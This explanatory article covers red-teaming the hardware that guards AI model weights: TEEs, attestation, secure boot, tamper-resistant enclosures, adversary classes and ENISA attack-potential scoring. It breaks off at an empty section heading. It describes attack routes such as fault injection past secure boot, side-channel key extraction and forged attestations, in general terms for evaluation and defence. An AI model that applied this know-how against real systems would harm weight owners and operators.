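# Red-teaming the hardware that physically protects AI systems

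## What hardware protects AI systems, and from whom?

Hardware red-teaming is the practice of attacking a device's protections with permission, as a real adversary would, to find and fix weaknesses. For AI systems, the hardware consists of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs), the processors and circuit boards around them, and the cases and buildings that hold them. AI developers, cloud operators and governments depend on this hardware to keep models secret and to check what a distant machine is doing. Manufacturers red-team their own products, and outside researchers then test them again.

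A company that has trained a large model might run it on a rented server in somebody else's building. The server holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that encode what the model can do. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief with the weights could skip that expense and would need little more than the model's basic layout and enough computing power to run it. The company never sees the server, but the building's staff can unplug it, open it and, if nobody is watching, wire something into it. The protections therefore have to hold against the people who look after the server.

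### The protections, in the order in which they act

When the server powers on, the root of trust runs first. It is the small piece of hardware and fixed code on which all other security checks depend. The manufacturer builds it into the chip, and nothing else in the machine checks it, so it works only if nobody can alter the silicon and the designers made no mistakes. *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, from the donor advisory organisation Longview Philanthropy, singles out flaws that patches cannot fix and that manufacturers can correct only in the next generation of chips.

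The root of trust then begins secure boot, a start-up process that runs only code signed by an approved party. The root of trust checks the signature on the first program, that program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If an administrator swaps in altered firmware (the low-level software that operates a device), the machine will not start. Secure boot does not protect against flaws in correctly signed code. It also depends on the signature check running as written, which someone with physical access to the board can try to disrupt.

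Once the system is up, a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights. A TEE is a processor feature that isolates and encrypts a workload, even from the machine's own administrator. RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an encryption engine encrypts data before they go to memory and decrypts them only when the processor needs them. An operator who copies the memory therefore gets ciphertext. Intel and AMD offer the feature in their processors, and the large cloud companies rent it out as "confidential computing".

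The same guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custody firm, that such enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which seems plainly too strong. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current TEEs rely on the manufacturer being honest and on people with physical access not attacking. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says more generally that makers do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker who can touch the hardware. In the rented building, a TEE is therefore a good defence against a curious administrator at a keyboard, but a much weaker one against the same administrator with laboratory tools and access to the memory and circuit boards.

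The company still has to check whether the TEE is switched on and running the right program. It does this through attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of its identity and the code it is running. The exchange goes roughly as follows.

1. The company sends the server a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old statement.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs the fingerprint and the random number with its attestation key, a secret key that serves this purpose.
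3. The company checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If both match, the company sends the key that decrypts the weights.

*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research group Flashbots, describes two assumptions that the user has to take on trust here. The manufacturer's attestation service must not issue fake certificates, and nobody in the supply chain may have a copy of the chip's key, whether copied when it was loaded or read off an unprotected chip. If either assumption fails, the company can receive a valid-looking statement that the hardware is secure and send its weights to an ordinary computer under an attacker's control. Anyone who later extracts the attestation key from a working server can forge statements in the same way.

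Much therefore depends on key storage, the part of a chip (or a separate security chip) that holds secret keys and lets other circuits use them without reading them out. Key storage has to meet the most demanding assumption about physical access, because the key must stay secret from someone who owns the chip and has time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists how to keep private keys from a chip's owner as an open research question. O'Gara and colleagues explain that chip security developed largely to protect users' secrets from outsiders, whereas in the settings they consider the user may be the attacker. Engineers designed today's TEEs and secure memories for other threats, so O'Gara and colleagues want them tested again before anyone relies on them.

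Seals and enclosures are the outermost layer. A tamper-evident seal is designed to show that someone has opened or altered a device, which helps only if an inspector comes and knows what to look for. A tamper-responsive enclosure is designed to detect intrusion and react, usually by erasing keys, so its sensors must notice the intruder before the intruder gets to the keys. Those sensors can also raise false alarms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a rate too low to matter on one chip can matter in a cluster of thousands. For example, one false alarm per chip every ten years comes to nearly three a day across 10,000 chips. AI servers are also hard to enclose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points to their heavy cooling and their fast links to other chips, both of which have to pass through the wall of the enclosure. Proposals such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees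 face the same difficulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes these as an extra processor on the device that makes verifiable claims about an AI chip's behaviour.

### Where an attacker can work

A chip-level attack targets the silicon itself, by opening the package, probing the circuits or disturbing them while they run. RAND calls this difficult but possible, and thinks probably only large organisations, including skilled state agencies, build up the expertise. O'Gara and colleagues note that the necessary microscopes and ion-beam tools are getting cheaper, but that any one security circuit is harder to find in denser chips with more layers.

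A board-level attack leaves the chips intact and targets the connections between them. The attacker typically uses an interposer, a device that sits between two components and observes or alters the signals passing between them. At the enclosure level, the attacker tries to open the case without leaving a mark or setting off a sensor. How much this exposes depends on whether the case surrounds a single chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack, which Longview Philanthropy leaves as an open design question.

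Facility-level attacks target the building, including its guards, locks, cameras and deliveries. RAND describes a raid on a data centre in Chicago in which the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. It also cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

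An outsider usually has to get through the facility to reach the enclosure, and through the enclosure to reach the board. The operator of the rented server already has access to the building and may well employ its guards, so guards and fences don't keep the operator out.

Side-channel attacks and fault injection recur at several of these levels. A side channel is unintended leakage of information through timing, power use, electromagnetic emission or similar effects. Fault injection means deliberately causing a computing error to skip a check or corrupt data. Side-channel attackers generally target keys rather than weights, mostly because keys are much smaller. Frontier weights run to terabytes. At a leak of five kilobits per second, one terabyte would take about fifty years to extract, and a 256-bit key about a twentieth of a second. RAND reports that many consider stealing whole weights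 through a side channel infeasible, but it takes key theft seriously and cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment.

### Who the attacker is

How good each of these protections is depends on the attacker. In their CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three classes of adversary by how much they will spend and how much they mind being discovered. A minimal adversary spends little and is very averse to discovery. A covert adversary will spend substantial resources but still wants to escape notice. An overt adversary will spend very heavily and does not mind being discovered.

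Longview Philanthropy puts typical private companies in the minimal class and rival states, at their most hostile, in the overt one. It directs its money at the covert class in between, reasoning that minimal adversaries can be checked without special hardware and that overt ones will probably defeat whatever anyone builds. This is a funder's judgement that nobody has tested by experiment, but it explains why so much of the work on seals and sensors focuses on covert adversaries.

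The logic of deterrence in the covert case fits on one line. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes it from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the cost to the cheater of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the gain is worth 10 and exposure would mean a loss of 200, an inspection regime that catches one attempt in ten is enough to deter an attempt, but no value of *p* is enough if exposure carries no loss.

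Suppose the rented server has a good tamper-evident seal that an inspector checks every month. If the operator is a cloud company whose customers would leave at the first broken seal, *C* is large and the seal may well be adequate. If the same server were in one of the data centres that the soldiers entered in Myanmar, the seal would still record a break, but that would not deter the soldiers from tearing the server open.

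Whether a tamper-evident seal is enough also depends on what it protects. CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, but it is discussing chips under export controls or an international agreement, where learning of a violation a few weeks late is still useful. Late detection can't recover stolen model weights, so a company worried about theft would want an enclosure that erases the keys when tampered with, even if every likely thief is covert.

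The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* takes the covert case furthest. Its attacker has agreed to monitoring and loses everything if caught once, which reverses the usual position in computer security, where a single failure can defeat the defender. The author expects the defender to have the advantage in a guarded building with sensors and unannounced inspections, provided that all parties accept a leak of a few kilobits per second. This expectation is based on a three-week research sprint, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for testers to check.

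RAND instead ranks attackers by capability. It derived five security levels (SL1 to SL5) from interviews with about thirty experts. For each successive level, it lists the measures a system would need to withstand a stronger class of operation.

| Level | Whom the system should withstand | Some physical and hardware measures that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Devices with a root of trust |
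| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres with logged visits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, sweeps for unauthorised equipment |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key hardware, advanced side-channel defences |

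RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The experts also disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even so, the scheme has caught on enough for a later RAND report to extend it from weights to algorithmic insights.

An intelligence service may have SL5 resources and still be a covert adversary, because it wants the theft to stay secret. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign service of this kind. RAND adds that companies will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

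### What counts as red-teaming

People use "security testing" for several activities, and it is easy to mistake a result from one for a result from another. Suppose the company with the rented server asks for evidence that its weights are safe. A design audit would provide experts' opinion, based on reading the schematics and firmware for errors. A conformance test would show whether the device meets each item in a published standard, such as FIPS 140-3, the US government's requirements for cryptographic modules. A penetration test of the cloud provider's office network might turn up a stolen administrator password, which would be important to know but wouldn't show whether the TEE keeps that administrator away from the weights.

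A hardware red team starts with an exact device, version and configuration to test, and a goal such as obtaining the key that decrypts the weights. It may use any route that its authorisation allows, including ones that no standard mentions. This freedom matters more than usual for accelerators, because a checklist can only contain attacks that its drafters already knew. Longview Philanthropy regards FIPS 140-3 as a good starting point but expects that securing AI chips will take new research.

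Red-teaming overlaps with auditing. RAND lists red-teaming separately from compliance with standards, and at SL3 it calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and code. Such a team will start by doing much of what an auditor does, but it must then make the attack work on a real machine. Testing on the machine may show that a flaw that looked serious on paper can't be reached, or that a design that seemed sound can be broken. In 2024 CNAS urged the US government to set up red-teaming and bug-bounty programmes for on-chip security. As a first step, it proposed a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security features of AI chips already on the market.

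## How does a hardware red-team exercise work, and how is an attack rated?

A red-team exercise starts with a claim that a test could disprove. The maker of the accelerator board in the rented server might claim that nobody who has the board on a workbench for a month can obtain its attestation key. This claim specifies what the board protects, who is attacking it and for how long. If the maker claimed only that the board was "secure", the testers would have no specific goal, and the two sides could disagree about the result with no way to settle it.

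Suppose the maker hires a laboratory to test the claim by attacking the hardware. This example is invented, but its steps largely follow the order in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), which describes how the security firm NCC Group reviews devices and their firmware under an industry framework.

### Before anyone touches the board

The two sides first agree on a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. Here the adversary is the building's operator, who employs competent technicians and can pay for good electronics equipment but has no chip-analysis laboratory. In 1991 IBM proposed dividing attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, calls this division a bit dated, because clever outsiders now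 rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have. It is safer to specify the adversary's money, time and tools than to name a category.

A hardware red-team exercise targets one board revision with one firmware release and one set of settings. For example, the security firm CENSUS examined whether attestation works consistently across processor and accelerator on early-access Google Cloud machines that combined Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors with NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Its findings apply to those machines, so anyone who rents a later release has to check what has changed.

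The maker supplies six boards because the testers expect to ruin some and want to keep one untouched for comparison. The maker lets the testers choose the secret key on one board so that they can check a partial result against the right answer.

The maker also hands over circuit diagrams, component data sheets, internal design documents and the firmware's source code, and names engineers who will answer questions. Kondziela and colleagues ask for much the same, and they can refuse to issue a public report if the maker has supplied too little for a thorough review. The testers need the skill to use this material. *Minimum ITSEF Requirements*, the rules for licensed test laboratories from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, requires evaluators to be able to read a microcontroller's source code and write their own penetration-testing software.

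Under the rules of engagement, the laboratory's staff may open, alter and destroy the boards, but they may not trick the maker's employees, attack its code-signing servers or take an extracted key out of the building. Each exclusion leaves out a route that a real adversary could use. Mao (2025), describing penetration tests of cars at the test laboratory Applus+, reports that some tests excluded hardware attacks that the threat analysis had considered. He also describes tests with very limited budgets and no ranking of the attack routes. A clean report from such a test is weak evidence that the hardware is secure, even if the testers were skilled.

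The next step is to set the laboratory's time and equipment. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) puts testing a new chip from scratch at about three person-months once the desk analysis is complete, and allows laboratories to deviate from this if they give reasons. PSA Certified (2024), an assurance scheme for the roots of trust in connected devices, also fixes the laboratory's time in advance. The invented laboratory gets three person-months and may use equipment costing up to €200,000 per item.

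The testers then write an attack plan. For each route to the key, they estimate the time and tools it would take and decide when to give up on it. For this board, they list intercepting the signals between chips, inducing an error during secure boot, and measuring the power that the security chip draws while it signs. They start with the power measurements because the chip's data sheet lists no protection against them.

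### From a first success to a retest

The testers begin with the board whose key they know. After some days their analysis returns several bytes, which they can immediately confirm are correct. This is a leak but not yet an attack, because ENISA requires evidence that the attacker would gain access to something the device protects. Testers need not run every experiment to show this. They may, for example, measure part of a key and show that an exhaustive search would find the rest. In this case, the testers go on to recover a whole key from an ordinary board and use it to sign a false attestation, which the customer's checking software accepts.

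A team may also stop earlier. In a recent job, Kondziela and colleagues injected faults into a device's main chip to get past the firmware checks in secure boot, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible. That is probably enough for a maker to start work on a fix, but it doesn't establish what resources an adversary would need.

Next, a colleague who took no part in the discovery repeats the attack on another board from written instructions. This shows whether the original result depended on an unusual board or one person's skill. It also shows how long the attack takes once someone has worked it out. In this example, that is six hours, compared with three weeks for the discovery.

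The laboratory reports the attack privately to the maker, who changes the firmware to weaken the leak. In the retest, the testers first run the old attack unchanged and then try to adapt it, because a fix can block the original attack without removing the weakness. They can still recover the key, but each board now takes two days. The claim that the key can withstand a month of attacks on a workbench is therefore still false, and the maker starts on a new board revision with a different security chip.

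Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), changing a certified product to resolve an exploitable vulnerability is a "major change", which should lead to re-evaluation. The Commission reasons that a bug fix to only one part of a product may still have unpredictable effects on the rest.

### How much should the testers know?

The laboratory in the invented case received full design information. Testers with this information, often called white-box testers, read the diagrams and source code and go straight to the likely weak points. Testers with partial information have roughly what a large customer could get by signing a confidentiality agreement. Black-box testers have only the board and must work out which chip holds the key and when it signs.

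Lecture slides on attacks against implementations (TU Graz, 2024) pair black-box testing with permission to use any means, including phishing and attacks on the development site, and white-box testing with a fixed configuration and a clearly defined asset. But what the testers know and what they may attack are separate decisions, so a maker can hand over the whole design and still allow any means of attack.

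The laboratory is given the design because it has only three months, while a real attacker may have years, or a former employee's files. If the testers spent two of those months on reverse engineering, their failure to find a weakness might mean only that they had run out of time.

ENISA also requires laboratories to account for the help they received when they rate an attack. If an attack depends on confidential documents, it earns points according to how tightly the maker normally guards them. Sharing the documents with an authorised laboratory does not lower their classification. An attack that needs closely held drawings is therefore rated as harder than one that needs only a public manual, even if the tester had both.

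A similar rule applies to special samples. An "open sample" is a device on which the testers can run their own code or switch off some countermeasures. The board with the chosen key is a "sample with known secrets". Testers can look for weak spots on such devices quickly and without destroying dozens of them, but they must then attack the real target. They score the attack once as they carried it out, adding points for the difficulty of getting the special sample, and once for an attacker who has only ordinary devices. The lower score normally counts. However, the laboratory must rate the attack as not practical if it would be impractical without the special sample, such samples are not public, and the maker formally asserts that users in the field cannot reach the function in question.

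Attackers can sometimes buy the equivalent of a special sample. ENISA uses the term "sibling product" for a product on the market that has similar features but fewer countermeasures, and makers must consider whether one exists. For an accelerator, the sibling might be a development board or a cheaper card from the same chip family.

Testers given full information may adopt the designers' assumptions, and they can only estimate the resources an outsider would have needed. ENISA warns that a careless estimate of the attack without special samples could lead to failing a product that deserved to pass. A black-box team measures those resources directly, which seems the best reason to pay for one as well, if there is money for two tests.

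### How attack potential works

The maker now has an attack that takes three weeks to find and six hours to repeat, and wants to know how serious the attack is. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rates attacks by attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment they need. More demanding attacks score more points.

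In Europe, two supporting documents set the points used to rate attacks on hardware. The smartcard document covers smartcards and similar chips. The other, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025), covers products such as payment terminals, in which a protective enclosure surrounds one or more circuit boards. Under the European Commission's regulation, version 2 of both documents applies to certifications that began after the regulation took effect in late December 2025. Certifications already under way by then can keep using the earlier versions.

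Both documents separate identification, which is finding an attack and showing that it works, from exploitation, which is repeating it on another device. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two. ENISA separates them because buyers of certified products need to know how the risk changes once somebody has published a script. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which a different attacker receives complete instructions. The final score is the sum of both phases.

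In the table below, the first number in each pair is for finding the attack and the second for repeating it.

| Factor | Smartcards and similar chips | Devices with security boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour 0/0, a day 1/3, a week 2/4, a month 3/6; over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 | under an hour 0/0; up to a day 1/2, a week 2/3, a month 3/4; over a month 5/7 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, expert in several fields 7/6 | layman 0/0, proficient 1/1, expert 2/3, expert in several fields 5/6 |
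| Knowledge of the design | public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, "critical+" 9 for finding | public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 3/4 |
| Access to samples | under 10 devices 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 | non-functional 1/1, functional 2/2, fully operational 4/4; multiplied by 1 to 5 according to number |
| Equipment | none 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke kinds 7/8 | the same |
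| Special test samples | public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9; finding only | no such factor |
| Window of opportunity | no such factor | unlimited 0/0, under an hour 1/1, under a day 2/3, a week or more 4/5 |

In these ratings, a proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes, while an expert can invent an attack or adapt a complex one to a new device. For smartcards, the maker shares restricted information with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement and keeps sensitive information within particular teams. Equipment is standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that, although ENISA treats these prices as a guide.

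The total then falls into a band, and the band describes the attackers that the device resists.

| Device resists attackers whose potential is | Smartcards and similar chips | Devices with security boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 31 and above | 35 and above |

A device's rating depends on the lowest-scoring attack that works on it. If one attack scores 40 and another scores 18, the device is rated as resisting only attackers of basic potential. ENISA therefore tells evaluators of security boxes to check whether knowing more about the design would reduce the samples or time an attack needs, and so lower its total score. It also forbids them to score each step of an attack separately and add up the results, because that would count the same expert and tools several times.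 The maker can challenge the scores, and if it cannot agree with the laboratory, the certification body decides.

Neither document was written for accelerators. The European Commission's regulation recommends requirement profiles for passports, payment terminals, tachographs and several kinds of security chip, but none for an AI accelerator. The scale is also used outside certification. OpenPRoT, an open project for platform roots of trust, uses it in its *Threat Model* to define the attacker. Companies that build on OpenPRoT must list each threat to their own version, along with the assets it affects and the countermeasures.

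### Scoring the invented attack

The security chip on the board is similar enough to a smartcard for the smartcard points to make sense. Because the laboratory used the board with the known key, it fills in two columns for finding the attack. It estimates that an attacker without such a board would have needed seven weeks instead of three.

| Factor | Finding it, ordinary boards only | Finding it, with the known-key board | Repeating it |
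|---|---|---|---|
| Time | seven weeks: 5 | three weeks: 3 | six hours: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | restricted: 2 | restricted: 2 | none beyond the instructions: 0 |
| Access to samples | two boards: 0 | two boards: 0 | one board: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Special test samples | none: 0 | sensitive: 5 | not allowed |
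| **Sum** | **15** | **18** | **9** |

The testers had the source code, but this attack needed only the data sheet. The maker gives the data sheet to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so the knowledge is rated as restricted. Repeating the attack adds no knowledge points, because the instructions already contain everything relevant.

The totals are 15 + 9 = 24 points for an attacker with ordinary boards and 18 + 9 = 27 with the known-key board. The rating uses the lower total, so the board resists attackers of enhanced-basic potential but falls one point short of the moderate band.

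After the firmware fix, repeating the attack takes two days. This raises the time score from 3 points to 4 and the total to 25, which moves the board up to the moderate band. A contractor with one night in the building would now fail, but the operator, who has the board for as long as he likes, would still succeed after two days. The maker's original claim is therefore still false, and a buyer who looked only at the band would not notice.

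The original six-hour attack rates higher on the security-box points, assuming the same chip sits in a simple case that the attacker can open within that time. Finding the attack scores 5 for time, 2 for expertise, 2 for knowledge, 3 for two functional samples (2 points multiplied by 1.5) and 3 for equipment, again 15 in all. Repeating it scores 2 for time, 1 for expertise, 4 for one fully operational device and 4 for equipment, which makes 11. The window of opportunity is then added. The operator runs no risk of detection in his own building, so his access is unlimited and adds nothing, for a total of 26. A visiting contractor needs undisturbed access for most of a day, which adds 3 and brings the total to 29. Both totals are in the moderate band, whereas the smartcard points put the same attack in enhanced-basic, so a score can be interpreted only if the table it came from is named.

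Thiebeauld (2015) published a real score sheet of this kind for an attack that extracted an encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis. Finding the attack scored 17 points, including 6 for critical knowledge of the design, and repeating it scored 9. The total of 26 is moderate on the current bands. If the confidential design documents leaked to the public, those 6 points would disappear and the total would fall to 20, which is only basic, even though the chip would be unchanged.

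Scores also fall over time for other reasons, so a rating applies only to the year in which it was given. When a laboratory invents a new technique, the time it spent on the invention counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets. Tools also get cheaper, and ENISA expects to revise its equipment lists from time to time.

Secrets shared across devices affect the score more than any of this. ENISA generally gives no points for repeating an attack if the first success reveals a master key common to all devices, because the attacker then has what he needs to attack the others. If every board in the invented case held the same attestation key, the score would be 15, which is too low for any rating.

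Giving each board its own key helps less than it seems to, because the customer accepts any chip with a valid certificate. A dishonest operator could buy one board, take his time extracting its key, and forge attestations for machines that contain no such chip. He would never need to repeat the attack on a second board, so counting 9 points for repeating it arguably overstates the effort he needs. Withdrawing the compromised board's certificate would help, if somebody noticed the compromise. ENISA similarly notes that an attack on a bank-style card that takes a week is not practical if the issuer deactivates a lost card's keys within days, but an attack on system-wide keys may be worth a year's work.

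The points for the number of samples also fit accelerators badly. On the smartcard scale, an attack gets no points for using up to nine devices. That is fair for cards, but it understates the difficulty of attacking a board that costs as much as a car. A real attacker would have to buy those boards, or rent out the ones he has and attack them between customers.

### What a failed attack shows

Power measurements on the new board revision, which has a different security chip, no longer reveal the key. The leak may be gone, but a probe may have been loose or the testers may have stopped too soon. The known-key board can again help tell these explanations apart. If the testers can switch off a countermeasure on an open sample, see the leak, then switch the countermeasure back on and lose the leak with the same equipment, they have good evidence that the countermeasure works. ENISA recommends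 this kind of comparison. It also wants laboratories to limit the time or number of measurements beforehand, so that results from different evaluations are comparable. A laboratory that finds no leak can then report how many measurements it took, which makes the result more informative.

Even when a well-run test finds no weakness, the result applies only to the samples tested. *Tamper Resistance* gives the example of memory remanence, the tendency of memory chips to keep traces of data after the power goes off. A product might pass a remanence test with one make of memory chip and fail with the same make bought a year later, because the chip's manufacturer is not concerned with remanence, which varies unpredictably even within a product line.

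Most reports cover many attempted attacks, and the reader wants to know how far a clean one should lower the estimated chance of a serious flaw. Let *p* be the chance of a flaw before testing and *d* the chance that a team would find the flaw if it were there. If *n* independent teams all report nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

Suppose that *p* is 50% and each team would find an existing flaw 40% of the time. Two teams would both miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In 18% of all cases, then, the flaw exists and both teams miss it, and in 50% there is no flaw. After two clean reports, the chance that the flaw exists is therefore 18/68, or about 26%. After one clean report it would be 37.5%, and it would take six to get below 5%.

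The result depends heavily on *d*, which is usually a guess. If each team would find the flaw only 10% of the time, two clean reports still leave a 45% chance that the flaw exists, which is hardly better than no test. A maker could estimate *d* by planting known flaws in sample boards and counting how many the testers find, although planted flaws may well be easier to find than real ones.

The formula also assumes that the two teams miss attacks independently. Hardware testers have much in common, partly by design. A presentation at CARDIS (2012), a conference on smartcard research, describes how laboratories use catalogues of attack methods and a qualification process to make their evaluations more consistent. Certificate holders want this consistency because a product should not pass in one laboratory and fail in another. But it also means that an attack missing from the catalogue is likely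 to be missing from both teams' reports. ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new attacks beyond its own list, but they test the listed attacks first, and the three person-months soon run out.

Suppose that half of all flaws are of a kind listed in the catalogue, which each team finds 80% of the time, and half are of a kind that neither team looks for. Each team still finds 40% of flaws on average, but the probability that both miss an existing flaw rises from 0.36 to 0.52, and two clean reports leave about a 34% chance of a flaw. Hiring more teams of the same sort hardly helps, because that chance never falls below 33%.

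Teams can share a blind spot for more ordinary reasons too. They may receive the same incomplete documents, test boards from the same production batch, or have the same exclusions from their scope. If the second team has read the first team's report, it may skip what the first team tried.

The IBM 4758, a leading security module for banks in the early 2000s, shows that testing only a module's enclosure can miss flaws in its software. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that its author and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the module between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way into the hardware, which is strong evidence that the enclosure was secure. But the author and a colleague, Mike Bond, found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. The flaws were in the command set of the banking software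 that most customers ran on the module, so more tests of the enclosure would not have uncovered them.

A second team is therefore more useful if its skills differ from the first team's. In the example with two kinds of flaw, suppose the second team finds 80% of the flaws outside the catalogue but none of those inside it. Each team still finds 40% of flaws on average, but together they miss only 20%. If both teams then report no flaws, the chance that one exists is about 17%, half of what it would be with two similar teams at the same cost.

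## What do manufacturers test, and what do outside testers add?

The manufacturer tests a chip first, and for most of development only the manufacturer can test it, because nobody else has the design. Its engineers know things that outsiders would need months to work out. But they share the designers' assumptions, which an attacker will try to break, and their employer wants to ship on time. Outside testers have different skills and incentives, but they usually start later and have less access.

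### From design code to finished chip

The accelerator in the rented server began as register-transfer level (RTL) code, text that describes how data move between a chip's circuits at each tick of its clock. Until a factory makes the chip, engineers can correct a flaw by editing the text. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* says that closing a gap at the earliest design stage takes no more than meeting time. After manufacture, the maker needs a "respin", a new version of the silicon, and the chips it has already sold keep the flaw. The article promotes a review service from the test-equipment company Keysight, which profits from early reviews, but its basic point that early fixes cost less is hard to dispute.

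Intel reviews a product's architecture and threat model before finalising the design, as Valamehr (2026) describes in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. Intel then analyses the design and code of the hardware, firmware and software, and holds security hackathons to look for attacks that cross between layers.

Engineers also test the design before the hardware is made. In simulation, software imitates the circuit, and testers send it requests that it should refuse. In formal verification, they state a property, such as that no program outside the security processor can read a certain key, and a tool tries to prove that the property always holds. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and stresses that they all start from a list of what needs protection. If engineers leave something off the list, nobody writes a test for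 it, and they may discover the omission only after manufacture.

RTL code describes a chip's logic but leaves out most of the physics, so it doesn't show how the real chip will behave when someone disturbs its power supply. Testers therefore also need to attack the first manufactured chips in a laboratory. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends both reviewing the RTL code and physically testing the chip with side channels and fault injection for its most sensitive parts, such as the root of trust and the circuits that hold long-term secrets.

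Countermeasures can be weaker in the finished chip than they looked in the design. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, gave its RP2350 microcontroller detectors that halt the chip when they sense disturbances in the supply voltage. It then hired the security firm Hextree to test them. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, even at the highest sensitivity the detectors missed enough disturbances to make an attack feasible with some effort.

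Firmware testing continues after release because each update can introduce new flaws, though these can at least be fixed. Intel's server processors have a TEE called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), whose firmware has a security version number that appears in attestations. Intel raises the number when it fixes a flaw, so customers can refuse a machine that still runs the old version.

This remedy fails if the flaw is in the root of trust's unchangeable code, because an attacker who subverts that code could make an altered program look like the corrected one. Sometimes the maker can find a setting that avoids the problem. If not, the owner must replace the chip or accept the flaw. Testing time is therefore most useful before manufacture and on the smallest, least changeable part of the design.

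### NVIDIA's attack on a part it had bought

Server makers don't design everything in their servers. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its settings and update its firmware remotely, even when the server is off. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built around its H100 accelerators, has one. NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team, which attacks products for the company, examined widely used BMC firmware from the supplier American Megatrends (AMI).

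NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The in-house testers had no source code and reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware, so they started with little more than a determined outsider would have.

Some of the flaws were elementary. The controller took slightly longer to reject a username whose first letters were right, which let the team work out valid names. It stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them. Another flaw let an attacker run code before logging in, and the firmware lacked the standard defences that make such flaws hard to exploit. The team also confirmed that a login weakness, publicly known since 2013, was still present.

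The team used the controller to get into the server's main operating system without a password. Its experiments also confirmed that an attacker could use the controller to switch off secure boot. On the rented server, an intruder working from anywhere that could reach the controller would have much the same power over the software as the building's administrator. Weights inside a TEE should stay encrypted, but a customer who relied on secure boot alone would be unprotected.

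NVIDIA sent AMI detailed reports, and AMI patched the firmware and coordinated fixes among its customers. NVIDIA issued its own vulnerability notices so its customers could act before AMI's formal notices came out.

The case is good evidence that an in-house team can find serious flaws, but weaker evidence of how such a team treats its employer's own chips. NVIDIA had little to lose from exposing faults in a supplier's firmware that its competitors also use. A flaw in the fixed code of an NVIDIA accelerator would be more awkward to publish. Raspberry Pi claims that most chip vendors' strategy is not to talk about their vulnerabilities. If so, the public record of in-house testing will over-represent flaws that vendors could admit with little harm to themselves.

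### AI tools before manufacture

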